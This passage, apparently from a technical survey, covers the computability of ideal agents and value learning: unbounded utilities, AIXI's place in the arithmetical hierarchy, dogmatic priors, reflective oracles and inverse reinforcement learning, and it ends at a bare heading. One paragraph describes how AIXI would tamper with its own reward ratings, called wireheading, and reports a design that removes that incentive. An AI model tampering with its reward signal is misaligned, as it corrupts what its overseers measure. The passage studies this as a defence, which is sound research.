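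Demski suggests that an agent might get the values it needs from logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them and revises those probabilities as it computes. Logical induction could produce a series of estimates of Ω, but they couldn't come with a computable guarantee of accuracy, since that would make Ω computable. So replacing utilities with desirabilities removes the difficulty for some beliefs but not others, even when the beliefs about every finite period are computable. The Jeffrey–Bolker theory also doesn't specify the language in which an agent describes events or how the agent should revise the values of those events when its theory of physics changes.

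### When payoffs outgrow probabilities

Expected utility can fail to converge even if a program can compute every utility. Under *algorithmic probability*, which Solomonoff induction uses, every computable hypothesis has a positive probability, and hypotheses with longer programs generally have lower probabilities. De Blanc (2007) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that, under such a distribution, the expected utilities of a computable utility function converge exactly when the function is bounded, meaning that all its values lie between two fixed numbers.

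If the utilities are bounded, the expectation converges. For the other direction, de Blanc considers an agent that sends a number to an unknown environment and receives a whole number back. For simplicity, the utility of receiving m is m. The proof lists all programs in order and defines B(n) as the largest output that any of the first n programs gives on the agent's next input, leaving out programs that never halt.

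1. B exceeds every computable function F infinitely often. If it didn't, we could add a constant to F so that B never exceeded it. But a program can look up its own position p in the list and output F(p) + 1, so B(p) would be larger than F(p) after all.
2. For each program that halts, there is a hypothesis that reproduces all the agent's data so far and then returns that program's output. For the first n programs, the probability of such a hypothesis is at least 1/q(n), where q is some computable function that never decreases.
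3. By the first step, B(n) is larger than q(n) for infinitely many n. Each time, the program with the largest output supplies a hypothesis with utility above q(n) and probability at least 1/q(n). Its contribution to expected utility is more than 1.

A sum with infinitely many terms larger than 1 can't converge.

Expected utility can be finite even when utilities grow without bound. If the nth hypothesis has probability 2⁻ⁿ and utility n², the expected utility is 6. If the utility is 2ⁿ instead, every hypothesis contributes 1 and the sum is infinite. Programs can produce payoffs that grow far faster than 2ⁿ, as the *busy beaver numbers* illustrate. The nth busy beaver number is the largest number of steps that a two-symbol Turing machine with n states can take on an empty tape before halting. The table weights each of these numbers by 2⁻ⁿ.

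| n | Weight 2⁻ⁿ | Busy beaver number | Weight × number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 21 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 107 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 0.03125 | 47,176,870 | about 1.5 million |
| 6 | 0.015625 | more than a tower of fifteen 10s (10 to the power 10 to the power 10 …) | too large to write out |

The true weights would be smaller, because describing a machine with n states takes more than n bits. But any computable penalty for length eventually becomes too small to offset the growth in utility.

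De Blanc's 2009 paper extends the theorem to an agent that alternates between acting and perceiving forever, with a utility function over its whole sequence of perceptions. The agent might give the ith program on a list of environments a weight of 2⁻ⁱ. If a program can find, for any given level, a history with higher utility, then every policy's expected utility is infinite or undefined. The proof uses environments that ignore what the agent does. Each reproduces everything the agent has perceived so far, then produces a fixed sequence with enormous utility. More observation doesn't help, because infinitely many such environments fit the data at every stage.

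de Blanc allows a perception to be any whole number. If each day has only finitely many possibilities, a computable utility function is automatically bounded, because a finite number of beginnings determine it to within 1. But his theorem also covers some utility functions that no program can compute. Suppose Nadia values a future at the number of years before her town ends, and gives an endless future some fixed number. A program can easily describe towns that last as long as we like, so her expected utility diverges.

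De Blanc considers several ways to keep expected utility finite. The agent could treat fewer environments as possible. It could also care about something other than its perceptions, which may be closer to human preferences, since people care about their families and not only about their perceptions of them. An uncomputable utility function can be unbounded and still have finite expectations. His example is the Kolmogorov complexity of the agent's perceptions, where an environment with an n-bit program can't produce a utility much greater than n. The simplest solution is a bounded utility function.

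### Ideal agents without a best plan

An agent with a bounded utility function may still have no best choice. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe an agent that is rewarded only for its first push of a button, and the reward is 1 − 1/t if the push comes on day t. Pushing on day 2 earns 0.5, and pushing on day 100 earns 0.99. Whatever day the agent plans for, the next day would be better, but if it postpones the push forever, it earns nothing.

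The problem arises because the utility function is discontinuous. As plans delay the push further, their values approach 1, but the history they converge on has no push and is worth 0. Wyeth and Hutter generalise AIXI, which maximises a sum of rewards, to any continuous utility function, and prove that an optimal policy then always exists. As with the conveyor belt, we can construct this policy from the best plans for longer and longer horizons, and continuity ensures that its value is the limit of those plans' values.

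Continuity is sufficient for an optimal policy but not necessary. The utility function for Nadia's original button is discontinuous, but the best plan is obviously to push it today. An agent with the 1 − 1/t reward can get within 0.01 of the upper limit by pushing on day 100, just as a program that can't always find the best dish can find one that is almost as good.

Wyeth and Hutter also have to deal with programs in AIXI's mixture that stop making predictions after a finite number of days, because no algorithm can weed them all out. Some of the probability therefore belongs to histories that break off. We can interpret this probability as the chance that the agent dies, and assign utilities to finite histories as well. Or we can treat it as ignorance about how the history continues, and for that case Wyeth and Hutter explore a rule that assumes the worst possible continuation.

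In one example, which policy is better depends on how a history that breaks off is interpreted. Each day, an agent chooses a reward of 1 or 2, but choosing 2 carries a 50% risk that the history breaks off before the reward arrives. The reward on day t is weighted by 2⁻ᵗ, so always choosing 1 is worth 1. If breaking off means death, with no further rewards, always choosing 2 is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3, and the cautious policy is better. The worst-case rule instead assumes the worst possible continuation, which gives a reward of 1 every day because the only rewards in the example are 1 and 2. Under this rule, always choosing 2 is worth 4/3, and the risky policy is better.

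The worst-case rule has an advantage for computability. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if a non-negative utility function is lower semicomputable, so is the highest expected utility an agent can achieve under this rule. They also state that such a utility function is continuous, but Nadia's button is a counterexample. The 1 − 1/t reward is another, so "highest" has to mean a level that policies can approach but may not reach.

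Under the death interpretation, the value may not be lower semicomputable if rewards are negative. A program estimating the value finds more and more ways the history might continue, and each one adds negative reward, so its estimate falls instead of rising. Even when the value is lower semicomputable, an agent can't always use it to choose between two policies, because either estimate might still rise. AIXI faces a version of this problem.

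### Goals without a deadline

An agent in the real world must also learn how its actions affect the future. Yang and colleagues (2023) prove that a learner can find a nearly optimal policy for any uniformly continuous objective from a bounded number of samples, if it can look up the objective's exact value for any history. Their version of PAC-learnability requires that the bound depend only on the required accuracy and confidence and on the numbers of states and actions. If the objective is computable, the learner doesn't need the lookup, and the amount of computation is bounded too.

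The proof relies on the fact that ignoring everything after the horizon, day H, changes the objective by only a small amount. The learner can therefore treat the problem as one that ends on day H and apply an existing algorithm. An objective that is learnable in this sense may still be impractical to learn, because the learner may have to treat each history up to day H as a separate state. With 10 states, 3 actions and a horizon of 66 days, there are about 10⁹⁷ such histories. Yang and colleagues deliberately set efficiency aside to find out whether any bound exists.

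Many objectives without a deadline are not PAC-learnable. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) studies goals in *linear temporal logic*, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". It proves that a goal in this language is PAC-learnable exactly when a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the agent has achieved it. "The door stays shut for two steps" is therefore learnable, but "the agent eventually reaches the goal" and "the agent never enters the trap" are not.

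Their proof uses a pair of environments that we can picture as a room with two levers. Each pull of one lever has a small probability p of opening the way to the goal, and each pull of the other has the same probability of dropping the agent into a trap for ever. Otherwise nothing happens. In the second environment, the levers are swapped. An agent that keeps pulling the right lever will reach the goal with certainty, while an agent that keeps pulling the wrong one never will. Until something happens, the learner can only guess which is which. To choose correctly with probability 1 − δ, it needs at least

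N = log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For 90% confidence, this is 161 pulls if p is one in a hundred and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The learner doesn't know p, so no number of pulls is guaranteed to be enough.

Discounting makes the problem learnable by reducing the loss from choosing the wrong lever. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1, but each step of delay multiplies its value by 0.99. If p is one in a million, even the right lever is worth only about 0.0001, so a learner that picks the wrong one loses almost nothing. Another option is to use an "eventually" operator that expires with a fixed probability at each step. Yang and colleagues prove in the 2023 paper that goals built from such operators are computable and therefore learnable. With a 1% chance of expiry per step, looking 459 steps ahead is enough to determine the value of a single "eventually" to within 0.01.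 Both remedies replace the original goal with one that gives less weight to late success.

The original goal can be achieved with a further assumption about the world. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, give the learner a *recurrence time*, within which the system will almost certainly have entered a group of states that it never leaves and visited each of them twice. The number of samples needed then grows only polynomially with the recurrence time and the other parameters. A lower bound on the probability of every possible transition is also enough, because it implies an upper bound on the recurrence time. But this upper bound can be very loose. For five states, transition probabilities of at least 0.1 and a 10% chance of error, it is about three million steps.

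According to *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025), a learner needs to know more than a bound on the time before recurrent behaviour begins if its goal requires it to keep returning to certain states for ever.

Continuity isn't necessary for learnability either. Yang and colleagues describe an objective that is worth 0 for the single history abaabaaab…, in which the runs of a's keep getting longer, and 1 for every other history. This objective is discontinuous, but a finite environment has zero probability of producing that exact history, so all policies are equally good and there is nothing to learn. Yang and colleagues know of no similar objective in the literature.

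### Whether people have such preferences

All these difficulties disappear if people's utility functions over histories are computable, and therefore continuous. But continuity rules out some ethical views. The history of a town that flourishes forever matches the history of one that flourishes for t days and then dies out, up to day t. If t is large enough, a continuous utility function assigns them almost the same utility. So anyone who thinks extinction is a substantial loss no matter how late it happens has no computable utility function over histories.

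Impartiality between generations causes a similar conflict. Andrade, Bastianello and Orrillo (2026), in *Future-blindness and the product topology*, recall Peter Diamond's 1965 finding that a ranking of endless income streams can't at once be continuous, favour every improvement and treat all generations equally. The proof is short for the kind of continuity that computability requires. If all days count equally, a history with one good day and the rest bad has the same utility whichever day is good. But the later the good day comes, the longer the history agrees with one in which every day is bad. By continuity, the two must have the same utility, so the good day adds nothing, which contradicts the requirement to favour every improvement.

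Andrade and colleagues study "eventually blind" preferences. If a person with such preferences ranks one stream above another, there is a date after which no improvement to the worse stream, however large, can reverse the ranking. They prove that, among a standard class of topologies, the product topology (the notion of closeness used here for histories) is the finest under which all continuous preferences are eventually blind. Their streams consist of real numbers instead of symbols from a finite list, but a continuous utility function over Nadia's histories has the same property.

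Bounded utility functions can also clash with people's judgements. Suppose Nadia gives a town that lasts n years a utility of n/(n + 100), and an endless one a utility of 1. This function is continuous and bounded, but she would prefer a guaranteed 10,000 years (utility 0.9901) to a 99% chance of an endless future with a 1% chance of immediate extinction (expected utility 0.99). Some people would agree with her, and others would find the choice absurd.

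One response is that infinite futures may never arise, and that we should understand agents with computable utility functions properly before asking for more general ones. This has some support, because any finite set of consistent judgements about particular histories is compatible with a computable utility function, provided that a program can generate each history. A finite number of different histories can all be told apart within some finite number of days, so a program can assign utilities based on those days alone. As with Richter and Wong's finite purchase logs, no finite list of such comparisons can show that Nadia needs an uncomputable function. The evidence would have to come from general principles that she endorses, such as equal concern for every generation, and people often abandon such principles when they see what follows from them.

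A computable preference can also approximate an uncomputable one. If Nadia thinks there is at most a 1% chance that the first push will come after day t, she can replace "the button is ever pushed" with "the button is pushed by day t" and misjudge expected utility by at most 0.01. The right t depends on her beliefs, and a plan that delays the push may need a later t. If a random program controls the button, no algorithm can find a suitable t for every error tolerance, because such an algorithm would let us compute Ω.

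## How far the ideal learner is from being computable

Even if Nadia's utility function is computable, a learner has to find it among infinitely many candidates while also learning how the canteen behaves. The best-known ideal learner of this kind is AIXI, which considers every hypothesis a program can express. No program can implement AIXI exactly, and how closely one can approximate it depends on seemingly minor details, such as how the agent chooses between two equally good lunches.

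### Predicting with every program at once

AIXI extends a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Suppose we write Nadia's lunch log as a string of C's and S's, for curry and soup. We feed a universal machine, which can run any program, a series of fair coin tosses in place of a program, and it prints symbols as it reads. Solomonoff's prior M(x) is the probability that the output starts with the string x:

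M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over the programs p whose output starts with x.

Here |p| is the length of p in bits, and the sum leaves out programs that add bits to one already counted. The predicted probability of curry after the log x is M(xC)/M(x).

Suppose the log so far is CSCS and only two programs fit it. One has 10 bits and alternates curry and soup forever, and the other has 14 bits and gives soup every day from day five on. The shorter program has 2⁴ = 16 times the weight, so the probability of curry on day five is 16/17, or about 94%. In reality infinitely many programs fit any log, but most are long and have little weight.

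We can also write M as a mixture of hypotheses. Each hypothesis ν gives every string a probability ν(x) that a program can approximate from below, and

M(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x),

where the weight w(ν) is roughly 2 to the power of minus the length of the shortest program for ν. It follows that M(x) is never less than w(ν) · ν(x), so M can do worse than any one hypothesis only by a fixed factor.

This property makes M a very good predictor. Suppose a program can compute the true probabilities behind a log of two dishes, and the shortest such program has K bits. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the expected sum, over all days, of the squared errors in the predicted probability of curry is at most about 0.35 × K. If K is 1,000, the prediction will be off by more than 0.1 on fewer than 35,000 days on average, or about 96 years of daily predictions.

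*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a short proof that M is not computable. In outline, if M were computable, a program could play a contrarian customer who looks up M's predictions every day and orders a dish with a predicted probability of at most 0.6. (One of the two dishes always has a probability of at most 0.5, so a good enough approximation of M will find one below 0.6.) After t days, M would give the customer's log a probability of at most 0.6ᵗ, which shrinks towards 0. But the customer is a program and therefore one of the hypotheses in the mixture, so the probability can't fall below the customer's weight.

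We can still approximate M from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−|p|) whenever a program p has printed x. A prediction divides one of these rising estimates by another, so the result can rise or fall. Predictions are therefore limit computable, but no program can approximate them from one side only.

### Adding actions

AIXI also acts. Each day it takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r between 0 and 1. In the canteen, the action might be an order placed for Nadia, and the reward her rating of the meal. The hypotheses are now environments, which give the probability of a series of percepts for a given series of actions. The mixture has the same form as before:

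ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ).

After a history h of t − 1 days, the highest expected reward that the agent can achieve is

V*(h) = (1/Γₜ) · lim(m→∞) max(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [ Σ(k = t to m) γ(k) · rₖ · ξ(eₜ…eₖ | h ‖ aₜ…aₖ) ].

The expression in square brackets covers one possible future up to day m. It multiplies each day's reward by a discount γ(k) and by the probability that this future occurs up to that day. Each max then chooses the best action for a day, and each Σ adds up the results over that day's possible percepts. The two alternate because the agent sees each percept before it acts again. This part of the calculation is called expectimax. The limit takes m to infinity, and dividing by Γₜ, the sum of the remaining discounts, keeps the result between 0 and 1. AIXI takes an action with the highest value.

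Suppose two hypotheses are left. The first, with probability 0.4, is that Nadia will rate every curry 1, and the second, with probability 0.6, is that she will rate every curry 0. She always rates soup 0.5. With one day left, soup is the better order because its expected rating is 0.5 and curry's is 0.4. With two days left and no discounting, starting with soup gives an expected total of 1.0. Starting with curry gives 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1, because the first rating shows which hypothesis is true. AIXI therefore experiments when it expects the information to add more reward later than the experiment loses now.

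### Degrees of uncomputability

The *arithmetical hierarchy* ranks problems by how many alternating "there is" and "for every" clauses their statements need in front of a condition that a program can check.

- "Program p halts" is a Σ₁ statement, because it means that there is a step at which p halts.
- "Program p never halts" is a Π₁ statement, because it means that for every step, p is still running.
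- "Program p prints for ever" is a Π₂ statement. For every number n, there is a step by which p has printed n symbols.
- "Program p prints only finitely many symbols" is a Σ₂ statement. There is a number n such that, for every step, p has printed at most n symbols.

A problem is in Δₙ if we can state it in both the Σₙ and the Πₙ form. Programs can decide exactly the problems in Δ₁, and those in Δ₂ are limit computable. Deciding the problems at each further level requires an oracle for the level below. A problem is Σ₁-hard if a method for solving it would also solve every Σ₁ problem, including the halting problem. Π₂-hard problems are harder still. We classify a function f by how hard it is to decide whether f(x) is greater than a given number.

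*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) locates the ideal learners in this hierarchy. The results depend on how the agent's value function treats environments that may end. The formula above is the *recursive* version, and Hutter's original definition is the *iterative* one. "Nearly optimal" means the agent's expected reward is always within some fixed tolerance of the best possible. An upper bound is a level that suffices, and a lower bound rules out anything easier. The "machine" is the universal machine whose programs determine the weights.

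| | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's prior | Σ₁ | Not computable, for every machine |
| Solomonoff's predictions | Δ₂ | Not semicomputable from either side, for every machine |
| Recursive AIXI, optimal | Δ₃ | Not computable, for every machine; Σ₁-hard, for some |
| Recursive AIXI, nearly optimal | Δ₂ | Σ₁-hard, for some machines |
| Iterative AIXI, optimal | Δ₄ | Not computable, for every machine; Π₂-hard, for some |
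| Iterative AIXI, nearly optimal | Δ₃ | Π₂-hard, for some machines |

The proof that no version of AIXI is computable uses another contrarian environment. If AIXI were computable, a program could simulate it and run an environment that gives no reward as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 every day after the agent first does something else. This environment would have some weight w in AIXI's mixture. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own behaviour, so in this environment the reward it expects from following its policy would eventually fall below w. But its expected reward from departing from that policy would be at least w, so AIXI would depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

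For some choices of universal machine, even a nearly optimal AIXI has to solve the halting problem. Leike and Hutter build an environment that encodes a program p in its observations and then offers two actions. One gives a reward of 1/2 at every step. The other gives a reward of 1 at every step if p halts, but if p doesn't halt, the environment never produces another percept. This environment is easy to program because it only has to run p before producing the next percept. When it has enough weight in the mixture, the value of the right action exceeds that of the wrong one by at least 1/8. An agent that stays within 1/9 of the optimum therefore always chooses the right action, which reveals whether p halts.

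Leike and Hutter state that AIXI is not limit computable. Their proofs show this for the iterative version with a suitable machine, because that version is Π₂-hard and no Π₂-hard problem is limit computable. For the recursive version, they prove Π₂-hardness only for the best policy in one specially built environment, not for AIXI's own mixture, so their proofs don't settle whether an optimal recursive AIXI can be limit computable.

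Part of the difficulty comes from having to learn the environment. If the agent already knows the environment, and the environment is computable and never ends, a nearly optimal policy is computable and an optimal one is limit computable. Recursive AIXI's upper bounds are one level higher for both kinds of policy.

### Ties and survival

Accepting near-optimal choices lowers AIXI's upper bound by one level because a program no longer has to detect exact ties. If curry and soup have equal values, the program's estimates of them may keep overtaking each other forever, so its choice never settles.

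One way to make the program settle on an action is to have it keep its current choice until another action's estimate is ahead by more than some margin. Since the estimates converge, the program switches only finitely many times, and its final choice is worse than the best action by at most the margin. If the margins shrink quickly enough from day to day, the total loss stays small. Leike and Hutter add that the margin can fall to zero over time at any computable rate, so the agent loses very little.

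The other difficulty comes from hypotheses that stop producing percepts. The recursive formula weights each reward by the probability that the history reaches that reward. Hutter's iterative formula weights the whole sum of rewards by the probability that the history reaches the horizon m, and then lets m grow, so it counts rewards only if the history goes on forever.

Leike and Hutter show that the iterative agent can choose a much worse option. Suppose it can order one of two lunches. The first is worth 1, after which the environment ends. The second is worth 0.01 and is followed by worthless lunches forever. The agent orders the second because it ignores a reward that comes just before the environment ends.

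The iterative definition is also harder to compute. In the recursive version, rewards are never negative, so a longer horizon can only add reward and a program can approximate the total from below. In the iterative version, a longer horizon can also remove reward, because histories drop out when they end. To compute the total, a program must determine which histories last for ever, which is a Π₂ question. Solomonoff's prior has the same problem if we exclude programs that print only finitely many symbols, and for some machines the resulting prior is not even limit computable. If the agent's lifetime is fixed and finite, the iterative definition no longer has this problem, and a nearly optimal iterative agent is limit computable too.

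An agent that uses the recursive formula and accepts near-optimality is therefore limit computable with an infinite horizon. Leike and Hutter think this meets their minimum requirement for an ideal agent. But a program still can't tell when it has settled on a good action, which is a problem if it has to act by a deadline.

### Learning values instead of receiving them

AIXI gets its reward from outside, so someone must already have turned Nadia's preferences into numbers. Wyeth and Hutter's more general agent can maximise other utility functions, but its designers have to supply the function.

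In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that is uncertain about its utility function. It scores a complete history h by the average

Σ P(U | h) · U(h)

over a pool of utility functions U, where P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right one, given everything in h. The agent then plans by expectimax as before. This need not make it harder to compute. Suppose its lifetime is finite, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a program can approximate both the utilities and their weights from below. The score is then a ratio of two rising numbers, like one of Solomonoff's predictions, and a nearly optimal agent is still limit computable. The pool can't consist of exactly the computable utility functions, though, because no program can list those and nothing else. It has to include functions that programs can only approximate.

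Dewey's formula doesn't specify where P(U | h) comes from, so the designers must decide what counts as evidence about values. They could choose a rule that counts Nadia's order of liver on the 12th as a sign that she likes liver or one that counts it as a slip, and the formula would work equally well with either.

Can Eren Sezener's *Inferring Human Values for Safe AGI Design* (2015) proposes a general framework that estimates a person's values from behaviour with a universal prior. How hard the estimate is to compute depends on how the person is modelled. If the model is a perfect planner, the learner must check whether each observed action was exactly optimal for each candidate reward function, so the problem of ties returns. A Boltzmann-rational model avoids this problem because the probability of each action changes gradually with its value. If the action values are limit computable,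 so are the probabilities and the resulting estimate. If the learner instead considers every possible way of turning a reward function into behaviour, many pairs of reward function and planner will fit perfectly, and the learner can separate them only by their simplicity.

Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, address another weakness of AIXI, which is that it would give itself full marks if it could write on Nadia's rating cards. In their design, the agent maximises the true utility of a situation and treats a rating as evidence about that utility. An agent that fills in the cards could still conclude that Nadia loves everything, so they restrict the agent to actions for which two predictions of the ratings agree, one from its model of how the cards get filled in and the other from its beliefs about Nadia's utility function. They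 prove that the restricted agent has no incentive to tamper.

The restriction requires two probability distributions to be exactly equal, and in general no program can check this. A version with a tolerance would be easier to compute but might allow small distortions. The ratings are also consistent with more than one utility function, since they cover only situations that occur. Finally, the design assumes that an untampered rating is correct, so if Nadia overrates whatever she ate when she was hungry, the agent will learn the inflated values.

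### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and so do all the weights. This matters little for prediction. A program in one language can run in another with an interpreter of fixed length, so Kolmogorov complexity and the bound on Solomonoff's prediction errors each change by at most a constant.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that AIXI has no such protection. For any computable policy, they construct a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI follow it. If the policy is to order soup every day, the construction adds an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture as long as the agent orders soup, but gives zero reward forever once it orders anything else. This environment gets a weight of 0.5, and the ordinary mixture gets 0.005. Every hypothesis still has positive weight,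 so the new prior is as universal as the old one.

While the agent orders soup, the two parts of the mixture predict the same percepts, so their relative weights don't change and the agent stays 99% sure that ordering anything else leads to disaster. It expects a value of at most 0.0099 from any other order, so it keeps ordering soup as long as it expects more than 0.01 from soup. If the value it expects from soup always stays above 0.01, it never orders anything else, but if that value falls low enough, the agent has little to lose and may try another order.

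Leike and Hutter also construct a prior that makes an agent with a fixed lifetime of m days indifferent between all policies. The machine that defines this prior uses the first m bits of every program to scramble the agent's actions. With two possible actions, every sequence of actions then leads to the same distribution of percepts. This machine is unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer, and the construction fails if the agent lives longer than m days. The dogmatic prior is harder to dismiss, since there is no agreed criterion for which machines are natural.

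In these terms, the agent can get the kind of evidence that helps by exploring, but not through more computation or more experience of ordering soup. Leike and Hutter's 2017 paper describes a limit-computable agent that explores whenever it expects to learn enough from it. In every computable environment, random or not, the average gap between its expected reward and the best achievable one shrinks to zero, provided that the agent's effective planning horizon grows slowly enough. But this standard compares the agent only with what is still achievable, so an agent whose experiment closes the canteen for good still counts as optimal if it can do nothing about the closure.

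The choice of programming language can matter for a learner of values even if the learner takes no actions. Suppose two utility functions fit everything Nadia could ever do. If the first function's program is 10 bits shorter than the second's, the learner favours the first by about a thousand to one, and no observation will change these odds. In another language, the second function might have the shorter program.

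### A customer who predicts the program

So far we have treated Nadia as part of the environment, but she may also have beliefs about how the program works. If she knows that it learns from her orders, she might order fish for a week to make sure it remembers fish. To interpret those orders, the program needs a model of Nadia that includes her model of the program.

AIXI's hypotheses are environments that programs can at least approximate from below. AIXI itself is harder to compute than that, so if two AIXI agents meet, neither has the other among its hypotheses. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, call this "a pretty fundamental flaw", because real environments contain equally powerful systems. A customer with a finite lifespan has a computable policy, so AIXI can represent Nadia, but she can't compute AIXI. Two ordinary programs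 that predict each other by simulation have a similar problem, because the first simulates the second simulating the first, and neither finishes.

Game theorists have studied this as the *grain of truth problem*. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer considered players who repeat a known game forever, each choosing the best response to their beliefs about the others. If all players give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use (a grain of truth), they converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain much by switching strategies. The problem is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

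*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. It considers the strategies that cooperate until some day t, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is also a strategy of this kind, so the set has the required property. If we add "tit for tat", which copies the other player's last move, the best response may lie outside the set.

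Their solution uses a *reflective oracle*. A program can query it about whether some randomised program outputs 1 with probability above p, even if that randomised program can query the same oracle. The oracle must answer correctly if the probability is above or below p, but may answer at random if the probability is exactly p. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will itself order curry with probability above 1/2, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be false. If it answers "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, the program orders curry with probability exactly 1/2, so both answers are permissible.

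When a program might never halt, the oracle can assign the missing probability to either output, so its answers don't reveal whether the program halts. This makes it weaker than a halting oracle. Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is limit computable. Their algorithm builds increasingly large tables of provisional answers, checks each table by running the programs it covers for a limited time, and backtracks when the answers contradict what the programs do.

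The set of strategies that randomised programs can carry out with such an oracle includes every computable strategy and the best responses to a wide range of beliefs about the set itself. Players who choose from this set can therefore hold beliefs that contain a grain of truth about each other. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the 2016 paper didn't fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one.

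Wyeth and colleagues also consider players who don't know the game. Such players may never find good strategies if they always choose the action that looks best, since one bad move can do permanent damage and caution keeps them from learning. The paper therefore uses Thompson sampling, in which a player draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts as if it were true for a while, and then draws again. Wyeth and colleagues prove that limit-computable strategies of this kind exist for any computable game, and that the probability that each player's strategy is within a given tolerance of the best response tends to 1.

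These theorems remove one obstacle to value learning. A learner and a person who reason about each other can both have consistent beliefs, at least in a model where both use the same oracle. But an equilibrium need not be what Nadia wants. In the prisoner's dilemma example, the players may end up either cooperating or defecting forever. The theorems also take each player's rewards as given, so the program can't learn Nadia's rewards from them.

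*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles for agents that predict their own actions as well as their percepts. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe with the agent in it. A universe that contains two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so a simplicity prior favours it. The agent therefore treats its own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, it cooperates because it expects the copy to make the same choice. In the canteen, such an agent would begin with some expectation that Nadia resembles it, which would help it predict her if she does and mislead it at first if she doesn't.

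### What approximate learners inherit

An uncomputable ideal can have good computable approximations. Leike and Hutter's paper on bad priors proves that, for any policy, some computable policy achieves almost the same expected reward under the mixture. As in the earlier lookup-table argument, a finite table can hold all the actions that matter before discounting makes the rest negligible, but the proof doesn't show how to find the entries. No general method can approximate AIXI's values to any requested accuracy, because a nearly optimal AIXI would then be computable for every machine, and for some machines it isn't.

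*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) notes that practical approximations of AIXI have become a key area of interest because AIXI is uncomputable. These approximations shrink the set of hypotheses. In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues replaced the mixture over all programs with a mixture over prediction trees that look back a limited number of steps, and they sampled possible futures instead of listing them all. Their agent runs on an ordinary computer, but it risks misspecification, because its guarantees now depend on whether the environment fits the smaller set. If Nadia always has fish on her late father's birthday, a tree that looks back 30 days can't capture the pattern, however many years of data it gets.

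For any program that predicts orders, there is a slightly longer program, the contrarian customer, that runs the first and orders something else. A learner that can predict every computable customer must therefore be uncomputable. Nadia can't simulate the canteen's program, but if the canteen shows her its prediction on a screen before she orders, she can still choose a different lunch.

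## What choices leave open when the chooser is assumed rational

Even if the canteen's program could predict every order Nadia will ever place, it couldn't identify her reward function, because many different reward functions lead to the same orders. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assume that an observed policy is optimal and look for the reward function behind it. They also assume that the chooser's discount factor γ (the weight of tomorrow's reward relative to today's) and the effect of each action on the state are known. Even then, a large set of reward functions fits the policy.

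A reward function that gives every state and action the same reward fits any behaviour. All policies are equally good under it, so whatever Nadia does is optimal. Her orders therefore cannot rule out that she is indifferent to every outcome.

Many less trivial reward functions fit too. A reward function makes a policy optimal if the chooser could never gain by departing from the policy for a single step. For each possible departure, this condition is a linear inequality in the rewards, so any mixture of two reward functions that fit also fits. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule gives the learner a definite answer, but Nadia's own reward function may not be the one with the widest margin.

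### Ambiguity that matters and ambiguity that doesn't

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of four states with rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4. Rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible environment, because they differ from the first set only in zero point and unit. Amin and Singh also do not require the learner to recognise a chooser who is indifferent to everything. Such a chooser may act just like someone with preferences, so a learner that always recognised indifference would wrongly judge that person indifferent too.

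The rest of the ambiguity matters when the learner must act somewhere new. In another of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps a second square, y, gives a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever doing so doesn't lengthen the path. Both explanations fit everything the agent does in this maze. If someone moves the walls so that x is far away and y is close, the agent will go to y only under the second explanation.

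In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules change when a government changes its policy, so past behaviour is a poor guide to the effects of the change. To predict those effects, an economist needs to know the preferences behind the behaviour.

### Potential shaping

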